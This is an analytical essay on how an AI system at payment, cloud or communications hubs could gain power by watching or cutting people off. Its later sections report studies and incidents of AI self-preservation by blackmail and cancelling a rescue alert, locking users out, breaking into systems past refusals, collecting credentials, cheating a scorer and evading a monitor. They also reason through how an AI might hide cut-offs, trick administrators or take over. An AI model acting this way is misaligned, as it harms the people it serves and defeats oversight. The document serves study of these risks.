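The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this kind of decision in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979). His examples included cracked codes and double agents, whose owners usually have to risk revealing them to achieve surprise. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) adapted the model to hacking in *Timing of cyber conflict*. The model can describe any resource that its owner may lose by using it.

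Time passes in periods, say years. At the start of each one, the owner sees how much is at stake now and knows how likely different stakes are in the future, but not when they will occur. The owner sets a threshold and uses the resource only when the stakes reach it. The model has five quantities:

- *S*, or *stealth*, is the chance that the resource survives if the owner uses it.
- *P*, or *persistence*, is the chance that it survives if the owner doesn't.
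- *w* is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit next year.
- *p* is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year.
- *G* is the average gain when they do.

Let *V* be the value of owning the resource. With probability *p* the owner uses it, gains *G*, and has a chance *S* of still owning something worth *V* next year. Otherwise the owner gains nothing now, but keeps the resource with probability *P*. Therefore

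*V* = *p*·(*G* + *w*·*S*·*V*) + (1 − *p*)·*w*·*P*·*V*,

and solving for *V* gives

*V* = *p*·*G* / (1 − *w*·*P* + *w*·*p*·(*P* − *S*)).

Suppose the stakes are 10 in one year out of ten, on average, and 1 in the others, with *w* = 0.95 and *P* = 0.98. An owner who uses the resource every year has *p* = 1 and *G* = 1.9. An owner who uses it only when the stakes are 10 has *p* = 0.1 and *G* = 10. The table gives the value of each policy for different levels of stealth.

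| Chance of surviving use, *S* | Value if used every year | Value if kept for high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 27.5 | 14.5 |
| 0.9 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| 0.8 | 7.9 | 11.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 8.7 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 |

When use adds no risk (*S* = *P*), the owner should use the resource all the time, since waiting only gives up the smaller gains. When use nearly always destroys the resource, waiting is worth three times as much as constant use. The two policies are about equal at *S* = 0.9, so in this example even a 10 percent chance of losing the resource with each use makes waiting reasonable.

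In this equation, using the resource lowers its chance of survival from *P* to *S*, so the expected loss is *w*·(*P* − *S*)·*V*. The owner should use it only if the immediate gain is larger than that loss, which is about 5.5 when *S* = 0.1. If a good cover story raises *S* to 0.8, the resource's value rises from 6.6 to 11.6 and the expected loss falls to about 2. A cover story therefore lets the owner keep a source for longer and use it on smaller matters.

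Greater persistence, by contrast, is a reason to wait for higher stakes. In one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, the roll of a die sets the stakes, and using the resource halves its chance of survival. The owner should use it on any roll if it has only a 10 percent chance of lasting another year unused, but wait for a four or higher if it would certainly last. Rare but very large stakes are also a reason to wait.

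For a rough idea of realistic values, Axelrod and Iliev cite research on previously unknown software flaws. Other people rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of browser flaws within three years, which implies a yearly *P* of 0.98 or 0.99 if rediscovery is the only danger. Attacks using such flaws went undiscovered for 312 days on average.

### Watching, acting and cutting off

Copying messages from a cable carries little more risk than having the tap there, so *S* is close to *P* and the watcher should collect constantly. A conspicuous cut-off prompts targets to find substitutes, which makes *S* low and favours waiting for high stakes. But watching is harder than this comparison suggests, because the watcher has to act on what it learns, and that action has its own *S*. Room 40 could read telegrams every day at little risk, while publishing one was closer to a cut-off.

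The decisions in both cases fit the model reasonably well. Britain waited until the stakes were very high and used a cover story to raise *S*. With ANOM, the police took individual actions that were unlikely to expose the source, then gave it up when *P* was about to fall sharply. Even moderate gains justify using a source that is about to disappear, because there is no longer any value in protecting it.

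However, the model counts exposure only as a loss, whereas the FBI wanted criminals to know about its operation. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that a full estimate of *G* should include such indirect effects, and that estimating the gains is the hardest part.

A source can also survive without secrecy. American access to SWIFT's messages continued after the program was disclosed because the banks had no alternative to SWIFT. In the model's terms, that source had high "stealth" even though it was publicly known.

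Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. It relied on four previously unknown flaws, any of which someone might have fixed, and it escaped detection for 17 months. Low persistence, fairly good stealth and high stakes all favoured using it early, which its makers apparently did. This illustrates the model but hardly tests it, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated the parameters after they knew what had happened. Parameters chosen this freely could make the model fit almost any decision. For example, they explain China's constant hacking of American companies by saying that China may have expected low persistence, or high stealth against careless targets.

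Axelrod and Iliev clearly criticize only one decision, China's use of a chokepoint in 2010. China controlled 97 percent of the world's exports of rare earths, the metals used in electronics and cars, and it halted exports that September after Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but it and other countries began investing in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had wasted a resource with high persistence and very low stealth on a minor dispute, and had lost the ability to coerce in the same way again.

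That conclusion has not held up well. China restricted rare-earth exports again in April 2025, and car factories abroad soon ran short of magnets. China's share of mining had fallen since 2010, but it still did most of the world's refining, and the controls helped bring Washington to the June 2025 deal mentioned earlier. Other countries had recognised the danger after 2010 but were slow to pay for a remedy. A chokepoint is more likely to survive being used if its targets build few alternatives, and they may build far fewer than they promise in the first months.

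### When a threat has to reveal the capability

In the model, a resource is either used or saved, but people can also threaten to use it. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that coercion works through harm that the target can still avoid. The target must therefore know about the danger, so a secret ability to cut someone off can't deter them.

Announcing the ability may not be enough to convince an opponent. James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) argues that states have reason to exaggerate their strength to get a better bargain, so their opponents have reason to doubt them. A demonstration is more convincing, but it also shows the target what to defend against. Even a threat that nobody carries out can lower a chokepoint's persistence, as Russia's response to the SWIFT threat of 2014 showed.

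This argument has several exceptions. Some capabilities remain useful after everyone knows about them because their targets can't escape them. Banks have understood the danger of losing dollar clearing for decades, but most still need it.

Someone can also prove that they have information without revealing how they got it. A blackmailer might quote one sentence from an intercepted letter, leaving the victim to suspect a friend or a secretary. The German investigators made a similar mistake about the telegram. This works less well if the blackmailer quotes many letters that passed through different hands, because the victim can then look for what the letters had in common.

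A reputation for unspecified capabilities may also be enough, as the FBI hoped after ANOM, and it doesn't require the watcher to reveal a current source. But like any known surveillance, it may drive people off the channel the watcher can read.

Finally, someone who wants to defeat an opponent, rather than get a concession, doesn't need to give a warning. Fearon notes that states may conceal their strength when revealing it would make a surprise attack less likely to succeed. This makes it hard to judge an opponent from its past behaviour, because if it is saving its best resources for a crisis, years of ordinary dealings will reveal very little about them. Axelrod warned in 1979 that leaders may be most overconfident about their predictions when the stakes become large.

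## What an AI system placed at a hub could see and block

What an AI system could do at a hub depends largely on which of four permissions it has. Permission to *read* lets it examine traffic or records. Permission to *recommend* lets it propose an action that someone else takes or rejects. Permission to *execute* lets it decline a payment or shut down a server itself. Permission to *change permissions* lets it decide what other people and programs may do, including whether an engineer can log in and undo its work.

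An AI needs only read access to watch a hub, but to use what it learns, it must also be able to act or communicate. To block someone, it needs permission to execute actions, or a person or program that reliably follows its recommendations. If it can also change permissions, it can make a block last longer by locking out the people who would reverse it.

### Payment hubs: scores that stop a purchase

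When someone pays with a Visa card, Visa scores the payment for risk within a fraction of a second and sends the score to the cardholder's bank, which decides whether to approve the payment. The bank's software commonly declines payments that score above a certain level, so a high score can stop a payment before a person looks at it.

People could not review all these decisions in time. Visa processed about 234 billion payments in the year to September 2024, about 7,400 a second. If software flagged 1 percent of them and each took one minute to check, about 4,400 people would have to be checking payments at all times, and shoppers would have to wait for each check to finish.

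European law partly recognises that a recommendation can amount to a decision. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. People can generally contest such decisions and ask for a human to intervene.

Other systems do the blocking themselves. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, scores each payment from 0 to 99 and by default blocks those that score 75 or more. Some thieves test stolen card numbers by trying them out on businesses, and in May 2025 Stripe announced that a new model had raised its detection of these attacks on large businesses from 59 to 97 percent. Those percentages don't measure false alarms, which were the main problem in the earlier example of a bank screening its customers.

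A cardholder whose bank has wrongly declined a payment can usually confirm the payment by text message or app and try again within minutes, or use another card. A business that uses Stripe can add a blocked customer to an allow list, though the customer still has to retry the payment. Closing an account does more harm, and getting it reopened may take weeks.

Fraud models read the payment details that any processor handles, and often information about the device. But they produce only a number for each payment and can't write to anyone or plan ahead, so the information they collect is useful mainly to the company that runs them.

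### Cloud hubs: agents that repair servers

Cloud companies now offer *operations agents*, which use language models to look for the cause of a fault and sometimes fix it. AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* describes one that starts investigating as soon as an alert arrives. It examines logs, code changes and recent updates, then proposes a fix.

Microsoft's equivalent, Azure SRE Agent, has two levels of permission. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, a Reader agent can examine a customer's machines and logs, while a Privileged agent can also change them. But a Reader agent can also close alerts and change monitoring settings.

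A separate setting determines whether the agent needs approval. In review mode, it proposes a change, such as restarting a slow application, and an administrator approves or denies it. In autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends review mode for faults in live systems and for security alerts. However, incident response plans default to autonomous mode, so a customer in a hurry may give the agent more authority than Microsoft advises.

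Even in review mode, the approval buttons appear only for changes to infrastructure. The agent can send emails, post messages and query outside data sources without approval, although customers can add their own checks. The standard safeguard is therefore better at preventing an agent from shutting down a server than from disclosing what it has read.

An agent that lacks a permission can ask an administrator to lend it theirs. In a long investigation, the agent can reuse the borrowed permission for every operation, but not for later tasks. Azure's ordinary contributor roles let their holders change a machine but not grant other people access to it, so a Privileged agent should not normally be able to change anyone's permissions. An administrator who can change permissions might lend the agent that power too.

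Amazon has given its agent less freedom. The agent was first allowed to make changes on 25 August 2026, according to *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026). It pauses before each change until an operator approves or rejects the request (AWS, *ApprovalAction*). AWS advises customers to give the agent read-only access for investigations.

An operator can stop a proposed change by refusing it. Some completed changes are also easy to reverse. In Microsoft's example, restarting an application interrupts it for 30 to 60 seconds. But deleted data may be gone for good if the customer has no backup, and nobody can take back an email once an outsider has read it.

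Each agent works inside a single customer's account, so it sees a small part of what the cloud provider hosts. An agent that ran Microsoft's or Amazon's own platform could affect thousands of customers at once. The documents described here do not cover such an agent.

### Communications hubs: filters and network control

Google says Gmail's filters stop more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. The filters read messages and act on their own decisions. A recipient can recover a message from the spam folder for 30 days but has to think to look there. If Gmail rejects a message outright, the recipient has nothing to recover, and only the sender can fix the problem. Google announced that from November 2025 it would reject more mail from bulk senders who break its rules.

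A filter can also block people whose messages it can't read. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, but it still closed more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. It can judge accounts by their activity and by other users' reports. Users whose accounts it closes by mistake can ask for a review.

Mobile carriers use AI mostly to manage their networks. In early 2025 Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced an agent that monitors the radio network, predicts problems, and recommends or makes corrections, such as moving capacity to a crowded area. It needs data on how heavily people are using each part of the network, but not on what they are saying.

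How quickly engineers can reverse a network change depends on whether they notice it and can still reach the equipment. Two outages that did not involve AI illustrate this. In October 2021 a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres and the internal tools engineers needed to repair them, and the outage lasted about six hours. In September 2025 a firewall upgrade at the Australian carrier Optus stopped hundreds of emergency calls over about 13 hours. The company's monitoring did not reveal the problem because ordinary calls still worked.

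The table compares the systems described so far.

| System | What it can read | What it can do without approval | Who can reverse the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud model | Payment details | Stop a payment, directly or through a bank's rule | Cardholder, bank or shop, often within minutes |
| Azure SRE Agent | One customer's machines and logs | Change infrastructure in autonomous mode; send messages in either mode | The customer's engineers, in under a minute for a restart; no one, for a message already read |
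| AWS DevOps Agent | One customer's machines, logs and code changes | Investigate and propose | An operator, before the change |
| Mail filter | Content that isn't end-to-end encrypted | Divert or reject a message | The recipient within 30 days, or the sender |
| Carrier's network agent | Load and faults | Adjust the network, if the carrier allows it | Engineers, in minutes or hours |

### Tests with a secret and an emergency alert

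The AI with the most power to block payments can't plan, and the agents that can plan usually have narrower permissions. Researchers have tested language models that have broad access to information and can act on it, looking for *misaligned* behaviour, meaning actions that a model's developers and users did not intend.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, the model handled email at a fictional company and was told to serve American interests. It could read in its inbox that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model could send messages without approval, and the researchers counted how often it threatened to reveal the affair.

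Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In a version adapted for models that had trouble understanding the scenario, Llama 4 Maverick did so in 12 percent of runs, OpenAI's o3 in 9 percent, and o4-mini in 1 percent.

The researchers also varied what might motivate a model to act. Harmful behaviour almost disappeared when nobody threatened to replace the model and its goal did not conflict with the company's plans. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) reports the general result that leading models would choose harmful actions under enough pressure to achieve their goals or keep operating. Telling models not to endanger people or reveal personal information made the behaviour less common but did not eliminate it.

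In another scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and an automatic system had called for help. The model had permission to cancel emergency alerts, which was meant for false alarms. A majority of the models cancelled this one in at least some runs, leaving him to die. Blackmailing the executive required reading his secret and sending a message, while blocking his rescue required permission to cancel the alert. But the scenarios differed in many other ways, so we can't tell from their results whether models are more willing to misuse information or to deny someone a service.

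Anthropic's researchers called the emergency scenario extremely contrived and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. Both scenarios left the model few options and gave it the incriminating facts directly. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5 percent when it wrote that it was probably in a test. The model may behave better when it suspects a test, or whatever made some runs seem artificial may also have made blackmail seem pointless.

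This complicates the later, more reassuring results. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never behaved this way in such scenarios. But its output also often included remarks that it was being tested, and some misaligned behaviour returned when researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with suspecting a test. The tests therefore probably overstate the improvement, though it may well be real.

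Other researchers doubt that such experiments reveal much about a model's aims. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compare the experiments with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read too much into them. The criticism is fair of studies that report a few vivid transcripts. It applies less to the blackmail experiment, which counted outcomes over many runs and included control conditions, although the scenario was still artificial.

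### A model that locked people out

The *system card* for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on the model's capabilities and risks, describes an earlier blackmail test. The model threatened the engineer in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said its replacement shared its values. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail him or accept replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as pleading with the people in charge.

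The system card also describes Opus 4 acting against users it believed had done something seriously wrong. When it had access to a command line and was given instructions such as "act boldly", it frequently locked users out of systems or sent bulk emails to journalists and the police. In one simulated case, it worked for a drug company and found evidence that managers planned to hide deaths in a clinical trial. It emailed American regulators and copied in a news organisation before the user could intervene.

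The model reacted this way without being able to check whether the evidence was complete or genuine, though its reaction might seem admirable. Anthropic warned that this kind of reaction could misfire if users gave the model misleading information. The officials who put al-Barakaat on a sanctions list had the same problem, though they had government lawyers to review their file.

Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for surprising, high-impact actions in 414 conversations designed to probe model behaviour. The classifier flagged 58 for Opus 4, or 14 percent, compared with 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. Many of the conversations were meant to provoke trouble, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

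Opus 4 was much worse at acting without being noticed. Researchers asked it to complete a harmful side task without arousing suspicion in a second model that monitored it. It never succeeded when the monitor could see its reasoning, and it succeeded in 19 percent of attempts when the monitor could not. A model like this might manage a sudden cut-off but would be poor at watching in secret. But Opus 4 is now old, and its successors are far more capable.

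### Access that nobody granted

An AI system can gain more access than its operator intended to give it through permissions. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models obtained a limited amount of private data and the credentials for several of the company's systems. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

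The agents gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and could have changed its private source code, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets. OpenAI mentions only one service that the agents knocked out, its own internal software-package server, which they had overloaded a week before the break-in, apparently as a side effect of heavy use.

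A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It appeared to be looking for the answers to its test. A later investigation by researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded instead that the agents had already found ways to cheat. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) explains that the attack became part of the agents' research into how to get the scoring system to accept the results.

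OpenAI's account largely agrees. Most of the agents had the answer they needed but believed that the scoring software would also check how they had found it. The software did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI also found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is at least a mild form of seeking power, although no one has found evidence of a longer-term plan.

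The outside investigators acknowledge that their work was weakened by relying heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to search the huge volume of records. They did not notice it lying but were not confident that they would have.

An OpenAI agent had also entered an Australian government website on 19 June, while researching public spending on medicine. The site publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records or deleted anything. The site stayed online until 15 September, when the agency that runs it took it down as a precaution.

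According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent broke in after the portal refused it some information. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the agent caused the breach accidentally while looking for answers. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI had not asked the agent to break in, but the agent is unlikely to have got past a refusal by accident.

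OpenAI opened a security investigation one day after the outage on its own server. The Australian agency had not noticed the intrusion in almost three months, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the intrusion might never have come to light if OpenAI had not told the agency. These incidents fit the human cases, in which disruptions were discovered much sooner than surveillance, though two incidents are too few to establish a rule.

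### Which effect present permissions allow

AI already uses the chokepoint effect at payment hubs by blocking individual payments. Banks and shops set the rules it follows, and a person whose payment is blocked can often use another card. To exclude someone from a whole network for months, an AI would need authority over accounts and the power to overrule the bank's staff. To use the panopticon effect for its own ends, it would need to be able to search past payments, remember what it found, and communicate. A fraud model can't do that, but a language model that investigates suspicious accounts might be able to if its operator gave it access to the payment archive and email.

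Operations agents at cloud hubs can mainly watch. They can read one customer's logs and settings, and Microsoft's agent can also send messages without an administrator's approval. The AI in the blackmail experiment had roughly the same combination of abilities, although server logs contain far fewer secrets than an executive's inbox. An agent can cut off a customer's machines only in autonomous mode or with approval, and it would need access to the provider's own control system to cut off many customers. In June 2026, Anthropic's employees withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every customer in one evening. An AI with the same authority could act as quickly, but it would also have to change the employees' permissions to keep them from restoring access.

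At communications hubs, whether an AI could read messages as well as block them depends on who holds the encryption keys. A filter for ordinary email can do both. WhatsApp's software can close accounts, but it can't read private messages without access to users' phones or a change to the app. A carrier's network agent also sees little content, but it could slow or disconnect service in an area if the carrier lets it make changes itself. It would also need access to subscriber records to single out one person.

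## Whether watching or cutting off would give an AI more power

Gaining power can mean a lasting increase in what someone can bring about despite opposition. By this definition, an AI that shuts down a server for ten minutes gains no power if engineers restart the server and carry on as before. It does gain power if it obtains a password that lets it control the server for a year, even if it hasn't used the password yet.

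If people can revoke an AI's access, watching is probably a better route to power than cutting people off, as long as the AI can also communicate. Cutting people off becomes more useful when removing the AI would do them too much harm, or when someone with legal authority backs it. There is no public record of an AI gaining lasting power by either means, so these judgements rest on human cases, a few tests and incidents, and much conjecture.

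### What watching offers

An AI can watch for a long time without alerting anyone. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian agency's Medicare statistics site in June 2026, and the agency did not notice for almost three months. Watching also works when the AI sees only part of the traffic, since one revealing message may be enough. The same information can also serve many plans. An AI that knew which companies depended on which suppliers could use that knowledge to persuade someone, to steal, or to choose whom to cut off.

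*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that an AI outside human control might break into private communications to blackmail or manipulate its opponents. Anthropic's blackmail experiment supports the part about using secrets, because many models used one that the researchers had put in front of them. There seems to be no public example of an AI doing the much longer task of collecting secrets for months to use later. To do that, an AI would need a memory that lasts from one task to the next. Operators often provide one, but they can usually read it.

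The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, argues that a hostile AI might spend years gathering knowledge, resources and subtle influence before it acted openly. Waiting that long makes sense only for an AI that expects to survive. Companies often replace an AI model within a year or two, and in Axelrod's model of secret resources, anything that will soon disappear is better used early. An AI might count on its successors to continue its plan, but that adds another assumption.

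### What information is worth

The value of information is how much better a person or an AI can do with it than without it.

Suppose an AI wants control of a system, and one of its ten administrators would fall for a trick. The AI can try only once. Success is worth 100 to it, and failure costs it 20 because the company would then restrict it. If the chance of success is *p*, the attempt is worth

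100·*p* − 20·(1 − *p*) = 120·*p* − 20.

An AI that picks an administrator at random has a 10 percent chance of success. The attempt is worth −8, so the AI doesn't make it. If reading the administrators' email lets it pick the right one 60 percent of the time, the attempt is worth 52. But if the AI can't contact the administrators, reading their email is worth nothing.

| | Cannot read the email | Can read the email |
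|---|---|---|
| Cannot send messages | 0 | 0 |
| Can send messages | 0 (an attempt would be worth −8) | 52 |

In this example neither ability is worth anything without the other, so crediting the 52 to one of them would be arbitrary. That changes if a random attempt has a better than one in six chance of success, the point at which it breaks even. If three of the ten administrators would fall for the trick, a random attempt is worth 16, and information that raises the chance of success to 60 percent adds 36. Information is therefore valuable only when combined with an ability to act, which can be valuable on its own.

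This may not favour cutting off, even though cutting off is itself an action. A watcher may need only to send a message, and operators freely grant that ability. In its cautious setting, Microsoft's cloud agent needs approval to change a customer's infrastructure but not to send an email.

The example also leaves out some reasons not to try. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares an AI's choice with that of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live under a false identity in another country. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money if she has to live that way, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how much she wants to avoid getting caught, and how much she likes her job. An earlier version of his analysis, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, sets similar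 conditions for a rational takeover attempt. The AI must be able to plan and have suitable goals, and its incentives must favour the attempt overall, which requires some realistic chance of success.

These considerations can easily reverse the result. If the AI values its ordinary work at 60, it won't give that up for an attempt worth 52. If it would lose 150 by failing instead of 20, even the well-informed attempt is worth nothing. Carlsmith concludes that developers can make an AI safer by shaping both its motives and its options, and don't need to perfect either. Limiting what an AI can read is one way to shape its options.

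It is uncertain whether current models weigh plans like this. In the blackmail tests, Claude Opus 4 behaved very differently depending on whether it wrote that the situation was real, which fits poorly with the model having stable values and probability estimates.

### What cutting off offers

Cutting someone off can force them to act, and the more they depend on the service, the more they will concede to get it back. Their losses depend on the harm per hour and how long the outage lasts. Suppose an outage costs a company $1 million an hour. If engineers can end it in six hours, the company should pay no more than $6 million to avoid it. If they would need 30 days, the limit is $720 million.

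An AI would therefore gain far more from a block that engineers can't quickly undo. Most of the automated blocks described earlier last minutes or hours once someone notices them, whereas Iran's banks spent almost four years without SWIFT. To coerce anyone, the AI would also have to make a demand, which would alert the operator. The operator could then revoke the AI's access, and other customers would start looking for a replacement for the hub.

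Criminals have made money from cut-offs even without legal authority. In May 2021, hackers encrypted data belonging to Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline and paid the hackers about $4.4 million. But this was a single payment, part of which American authorities later recovered, and it gave the hackers no continuing control over the pipeline. An AI could perhaps use such a payment to buy computing power, which would be a lasting gain if the AI could keep it.

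**Could an AI hide a cut-off?** It might disguise one as a fault or a fraud decision. A customer whose card fails has little reason to suspect anything deliberate, and Ukraine had to test Starlink repeatedly to support its claim that the speed limits were intentional. But a disguised cut-off can't compel anyone, because a target who thinks the system is broken doesn't know what to concede. The AI could still use it for sabotage, such as delaying an investigator at a critical moment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, makes a similar suggestion in *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* It expects a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, to stay covert until it is confident of winning. It thinks any visible activity before then would probably serve to cause chaos or distract people.

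Repeated refusals are harder to pass off as mistakes. If a bank wrongly declines 1 percent of legitimate payments, and each decision is independent, the chance of it wrongly declining three in a row is one in a million. In practice, refusals cluster because the same software tends to flag the same customer again, which would make an AI's deliberate refusals somewhat less suspicious.

**What if people depend on the AI too much to remove it?** Hendrycks and colleagues describe how this might happen. Companies use AI to keep up with competitors that already do, and business then moves too fast for human managers. People lose the skills they would need to take over again. Eventually, turning off the AI would be like turning off the power grid, so its operators leave it running even if they distrust it.

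This is plausible, but an AI's leverage is usually limited to the cost of replacing it with another AI. A bank that can't manage without fraud-detection software might still be able to change suppliers over a weekend. The AI has much more leverage if there is only one adequate supplier, or if all the suppliers' models have the same fault.

Hubs run by humans provide some evidence that users can remain dependent on a hub after it has been abused. Banks stayed with SWIFT after the American surveillance program came to light, and most still need dollar clearing despite decades of sanctions. The evidence about AI is much weaker. Fable 5 was so new when Anthropic withdrew it that little can be learned from the episode about a model that companies have relied on for years.

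### Jurisdiction and delegated access

A government usually keeps its authority over a hub even if it loses a password or an employee. It can order the hub's operator to act and punish a refusal, and companies abroad often do more than the law requires because they fear penalties. The government can also announce its power without losing it. An AI has only the access that people give it or that it steals. If it openly told a bank to drop a customer, the bank would have no reason to obey, and whoever runs the AI would have good reason to shut it down.

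An AI might get around this by influencing people who do have jurisdiction. For example, an AI that prepares evidence files for a government's sanctions investigators could read financial records and recommend names, but it couldn't freeze anyone's money. If officials came to rely on its files, a misleading one could put an innocent company on the sanctions list, and banks around the world would then cut the company off. Human officials listed al-Barakaat on evidence that the FBI could not later substantiate, so a bad file can get through. Using an AI this way is still conjecture, and the lawyers who review the files might catch the deception.

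Stolen access is better suited to watching than to cutting off. Like Salt Typhoon's hackers, an AI with stolen credentials would have good reason to avoid causing an outage, because engineers investigating it could discover the intrusion.

### A hidden misaligned AI

The best-known account of a hidden AI comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to one chapter, outlines the scenario. An AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly. It then pretends to be well behaved while it secretly works out a long-term plan and, if necessary, escapes human control. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition.

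Watching would be more useful to an AI in the secret phase, and cutting off in the open phase, when the AI no longer has to fear losing its access. By then it would have what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for "complete world domination". Carlsmith notes that an AI able to take over very easily would barely need to consider failure. In the administrator example, an attempt with a 99 percent chance of success is worth 98.8, and perfect information would add only 1.2. Watching would therefore help most before the AI had such an advantage, when better information could make a bad gamble worth taking.

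Experiments support parts of this account. Claude Opus 4 sometimes completed a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that couldn't see its reasoning, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face collected credentials that nobody had given them. It is conjecture that an AI would keep a hostile plan secret for years, or that one system would become too powerful for everyone else to resist.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the assumption that much greater intelligence brings equally greater power. Bostrom notes that a fairly small increase in brain size helped humans dominate other animals. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and asks whether a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse. Carlsmith takes the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously, but is much less sure that an AI without one would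 find a takeover attempt worthwhile.

### An AI that serves a few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, considers how a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company might use AI to seize power. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders or reveal them. AI systems that replaced these people could be openly loyal to one leader. A developer could also train them to be secretly loyal to someone and to pass this loyalty on to the systems they help build.

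Cutting off is much more useful to such a group than to an AI acting alone, because its leader may already have jurisdiction. A president who can order banks and cloud providers to drop his opponents doesn't rely on access that an engineer could revoke. Employees at those companies or in the government might still resist, but replacing them with obedient AI systems would remove that check.

But AI would probably add even more to the group's ability to watch. Reading what a hub collects takes a lot of labour (hundreds of analysts worked on Tempora alone), while a handful of people can carry out a cut-off. Forethought notes that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could expand surveillance and use it to enforce minor laws selectively against political opponents.

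Besides watching people or cutting them off, someone who controls a hub could change the messages passing through it, and may then not need to block any. In one scenario Forethought describes, most military personnel consult the same AI adviser, and conspirators hack it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and can't be stopped. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would make such an attack harder and also give users an alternative if one provider cut them off.

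The human motive for seizing power is well established, with more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. The technical part is more speculative, and Forethought says its scenarios require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. Researchers have trained models that conceal their aims until a trigger appears, but there seems to be no public case of a widely used model with a secret loyalty.

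### Handing over control without a seizure

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI plotted against them and no group attempted a coup. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. About 60 percent of US GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, companies would depend less on employees, and governments less on income taxes. Companies and governments that insisted on close human oversight would tend to lose out to faster competitors.

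In this scenario, dependence matters more than secret knowledge, because people hand over decisions openly and then can't take them back without losing services they need. Even without threats, a government that can't collect taxes or pay pensions without AI is in much the same position as a bank that needs dollar clearing. Watching would still matter, since a state with AI surveillance might predict and stop protests before they had any effect.

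Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed and changed course, a remedy in one place may weaken their position in another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and support everyone who had lost work. People would then depend on the state for income, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Laws requiring human approval for critical decisions would help, but they would also slow companies down and give them a reason to evade the rules. Kulveit and colleagues consider such limits mostly stopgaps.

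The argument's best evidence is that states living on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens, which supports the claim that governments behave differently when they don't need people's taxes. The claim that AI will replace most human labour is a forecast, and the claim that the loss of control would be permanent is more speculative still. Even some people who doubt takeover scenarios leave open the possibility of a peaceful, lawful handover. One critic, in the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, conceded that his objections did not apply to it.

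### Whether capability becomes power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that more capable AI will naturally become more powerful. They call AI a "normal" technology and liken it to electricity (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). According to the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they expect people and organisations to remain in control, and more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. They therefore think safety depends mainly on institutions, incentives and regulation (dkalish, *Existential and/or Normal Technology*).

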